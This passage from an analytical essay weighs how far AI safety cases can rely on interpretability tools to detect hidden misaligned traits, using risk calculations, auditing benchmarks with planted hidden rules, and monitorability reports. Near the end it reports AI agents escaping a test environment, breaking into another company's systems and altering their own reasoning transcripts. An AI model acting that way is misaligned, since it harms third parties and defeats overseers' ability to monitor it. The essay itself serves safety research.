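p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − a))

Suppose that p and a are both 5%. The table shows the risk after each possible result:

| Sensitivity | Risk after a clean result | Risk after an alarm |
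|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.55% | 49% |
| 0.4 | 3.2% | 30% |
| 0.05 | 5.0% | 5.0% |

With a sensitivity of 0.9, a clean result cuts the risk to about a ninth. With a sensitivity of 0.4, a clean result cuts the risk by only about a third, but an alarm still raises it sixfold. A tool with low sensitivity can therefore be useful for finding leads but nearly useless for showing that a problem is absent. When the sensitivity equals the false alarm rate, neither a clean result nor an alarm changes the risk.

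The 5% prior is a judgement, and people who choose a different prior will get a different remaining risk. With a prior of 20%, a clean result leaves a risk of 2.6% if sensitivity is 0.9 and 13.6% if it is 0.4.

The sensitivity in this formula has to cover every way of missing the trait, including looking at the wrong layer. Suppose that a tool detects 90% of the traits that are active, present at an examined layer and readable there. Suppose also that a bad trait has a 95% chance of being active on the test prompts, a 70% chance of then being at an examined layer, and an 80% chance of having a readable form there. The overall sensitivity is

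0.95 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 0.48

and a clean result leaves a risk of 2.8%, five times the 0.55% that the developer would calculate from the tool's test score alone. If the developer examined every layer, and the tool worked equally well at all of them without more false alarms, the overall sensitivity would rise to 0.68 and the risk would fall to 1.7%. These probabilities are invented, and for a real model nobody knows them well.

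Selective reporting can have an effect of similar size. Suppose a tool finds a planted trait in 90% of test models at layer 14 but only 40% at layer 20, and the researchers publish only the layer 14 result. If a real trait is equally likely to be readable at either layer, and the developer examines the layer where it is readable, the average sensitivity is 65% and a clean result leaves a 1.9% chance that the model has the trait. Someone who saw only the published result would again calculate 0.55%.

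Alarms can also go unreported. An investigator who sees a suspicious latent at layer 8 might decide that the SAE is unreliable there and never report the latent. This could be the right decision, but investigators can use a known depth failure to explain away any unwelcome result. If a developer explained away half of all alarms, whether true or false, a clean report from a tool with a sensitivity of 0.9 would leave a risk of 2.9%.

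### Checking more layers

A developer may be able to make up for a weak tool by applying it at many layers, but this works less well if the tool misses the same traits at each one.

Take a check with a sensitivity of 0.4 and a false alarm rate of 5% at every layer. If errors at different layers are independent, five clean results leave a risk of 0.53%, about the same as one clean result from a tool with a sensitivity of 0.9. Now suppose instead that the tool cannot read half of all bad traits at any layer, perhaps because they have a non-linear form. For these traits it raises an alarm only by chance, 5% of the time, as it would for a harmless model. It detects each of the other traits 75% of the time at each layer, so the average sensitivity at one layer is still 0.4. The results after several checks are very different:

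| Layers checked, all clean | Risk if errors are independent | Risk if half of traits are unreadable | Chance that a harmless model passes every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 3.2% | 95% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 2.7% | 90% |
| 5 | 0.53% | 2.6% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 2.6% | 60% |

When half of the traits are unreadable, almost all the benefit comes from the second layer, and adding more layers cannot bring the risk below about 2.6%. Each added layer also makes false alarms more likely. With ten layers, a harmless model has a 40% chance of setting off at least one alarm. This gives the developer a reason to raise the threshold, which lowers sensitivity.

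Real errors probably fall between these two cases. Lawson and colleagues found that activations at adjacent layers are similar, so checking both layers 13 and 14 may add little to checking one of them. Adding a second tool may also add little if both tools look for fixed directions in the activations, as linear probes, SAEs and lenses do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, look at single neurons instead, which need no trained dictionary or labels. But they choose these neurons partly by Jacobian lens readouts, so the lens's unreliability at early layers could affect which neurons they choose.

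Behavioural tests and interpretability tools can fail in different ways. A model that lies in its answers may not disguise its activations, so a white-box check can catch deception that behavioural tests miss. But both would miss a trait that stays dormant during testing.

The sub-claims in a safety case may not be independent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely". Of the four sub-claims supporting this, Anthropic grades two "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them. One draws on experience with earlier models and another on the alignment assessment. If the assessment could not detect some trait, the company might also have missed it in earlier models, and both sub-claims would then be wrong for the same reason.

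### Evidence on sensitivity

Researchers measure sensitivity by training models to have a hidden trait and asking auditors, human or AI, to find it. They cannot use natural examples of deception because they have no list of models known to be deceptive.

In an auditing exercise, the planted trait has to be hard to discover without the tool. If a model would confess the trait when asked, an auditor who finds it with an SAE has not shown that the SAE was needed. Anthropic reports that in its own exercises, it had to use heavy-handed training to give a model a coherent misaligned objective, and then intensive adversarial training to keep the model from readily confessing it. The company takes this as some evidence that such objectives rarely arise by accident.

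In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark around this problem. They finetuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, each with a hidden rule for answering yes or no from ten fields of information. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy based on fields such as the level of oversight and whether logging is on. Each rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. Zhong and colleagues call this number the tree's depth, which is unrelated to layer depth.

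A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned no explanations, and a third learned to explain their answers by a false rule based on other fields. GPT-5.1 guessed each model's rule from ten inputs, the model's answers to them, and the output of at most one tool on the same inputs. GPT-4.1 then used this guess to predict the model's answers to the other 90 inputs, and the score is the share it predicted correctly.

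For the models with truthful explanations, asking for the explanation worked at least as well as any white-box tool. For the other models, gradient-based methods improved accuracy by three to five percentage points. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. An automated search over 78 further experiments found only modest improvements over the gradient-based methods.

Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to what the tools respond to. Gradients mostly reflected which fields determined the decision, while the other tools' outputs mostly reflected which fields and values were in the prompt, whether or not the rule used them.

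They also prove a limit on how much any white-box tool can help. If D is the set of example answers, V the model's explanation, X a new input, Y the model's answer to it and W the tool's output, then

best accuracy with W − best accuracy without W ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I is the information that the tool's output adds about the answer, given everything else. If a model has already explained itself fully and truthfully, I is zero and no tool can improve the prediction. For a safety case, this means that an interpretability result deserves credit only for what it adds to the black-box evidence.

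Zhong and colleagues expect tools that do poorly in such a simple setting to do no better on real audits. That is plausible but not certain. They planted the rules by training a small number of added weights and used SAEs from the Gemma Scope suite, which may have had no latents for the new rules. A trait that a model acquired during its main training could leave a clearer trace. Pando's score also differs from sensitivity as used above, because it measures how well an auditor predicts answers rather than how often a tool detects a bad trait.

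Other exercises gave more favourable results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. The agents did better than the baselines and sometimes succeeded without access to the model's training data. Shone and Dunlap report that comparing the neurons of a finetuned model with those of the original helps an auditor find hidden behaviours. When used to detect harmful text, the neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Both studies concern behaviours that readers can describe in words, while success on Pando requires identifying the exact conditions behind a decision. This difference could explain much of the disagreement.

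Shone and Dunlap also tested models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A safety case could claim that such a model is harmless because it fails questions about the subject. A white-box tool only has to find the knowledge once to refute that claim, so its sensitivity matters much less here.

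Small exercises leave the sensitivity very uncertain. If auditors find the trait in 9 of 10 planted models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 99.7%. With the 5% prior and false alarm rate used above, the risk after a clean result could then be from 0.01% to 2.4%. To show with 95% confidence that the sensitivity is at least 0.9, auditors would have to find the trait in 29 out of 29 models. Showing this for several layers would require separate results for each layer, though auditors could reuse the same planted models.

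### How far to rely on the tools

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that interpretability will not lead to highly reliable safeguards, though he once believed it could. Current tools miss things, and researchers lack a ground truth to check them against. Models seem to contain many messy special-case rules alongside their cleaner structure. A capable model might learn to compute in ways the tools cannot read. Above all, it is hard to prove that a model is not deceptive, because nobody can say how much of the model one must understand to rule deception out.

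Nanda suggests that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. By the same calculation as before, auditors would have to find about 3,000 planted traits in a row to show 99.9% sensitivity with 95% confidence. But Nanda thinks black-box methods have equally deep problems, and recommends combining many imperfect defences. A less accurate tool can still improve the combination if it makes different mistakes from the others, as the table on checking several layers suggests.

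One commenter suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could avoid having to prove a negative by running only that part, leaving out anything that might be hidden in the rest. Another replied that no existing explanation accounts for more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers have tried to explain. Nanda added that an SAE's reconstruction can preserve information that people don't understand, for example in the exact strengths of its latents.

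Another commenter argued that nobody needs a complete search for deception, because it would be enough to know whether deception is rising or falling from one generation of models to the next. This is easier because a tool that misses half of the cases can still show a trend, as long as it misses the same share each time. If a new model represents deception at a different depth and the auditors keep using the old layer, they could see a fall that has not happened.

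Nanda's interpretability team at DeepMind has moved in a similar direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on problems that matter for safety, with measurable progress on each. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading a model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when these fail. The team's negative results with SAEs fit this approach. Tasks with measurable progress can give a safety case an error rate, which a list of interesting latents cannot. The post's main example is work at Anthropic that steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to be less aware of being in a test. Interpretability made that behavioural test more informative, and the conclusion doesn't depend on a search that found nothing.

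The case for relying more on interpretability is largely that the main alternative is weakening. Developers can often catch bad behaviour by having another AI read a model's written reasoning. But the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. Lindsey (2026) gives two examples in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

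Lindsey concludes that reading activations directly has become more urgent. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. These positions are consistent because worse written reasoning makes an internal monitor more valuable by comparison, but no more sensitive. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns more broadly that the limits of many monitoring techniques, most of them new, are still poorly known.

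Anthropic's overall risk estimates have so far depended more on other evidence. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, the company still called the risk very low for Mythos Preview, though higher than for earlier models. In August it raised its estimate to "low", and according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), it attributed the increase to recent cybersecurity incidents.

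One such incident, at OpenAI, shows what investigators lack when they cannot look inside a model. In July 2026, AI agents there escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the investigation by two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, which worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and from the agents' message board. The agents had looked for ways to alter their transcripts, and METR found successful small alterations in about 7% of those it evaluated. METR could not run the main model involved, and neither its 91-page report nor OpenAI's account mentions interpretability.

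Henry takes this as a reason to develop internal monitoring, because a model does not change what it computes by editing its transcripts. OpenAI's monitor for written reasoning was not running at the time, so the incident does not show that reading such reasoning had failed. OpenAI says the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. An internal monitor might not have worked, since DeepMind's team says most interpretability techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", including those of agents on long tasks. But even an internal monitor with a sensitivity of only 0.4 would have had a fair chance of raising an alarm, which investigators could have followed up whichever layer it came from.
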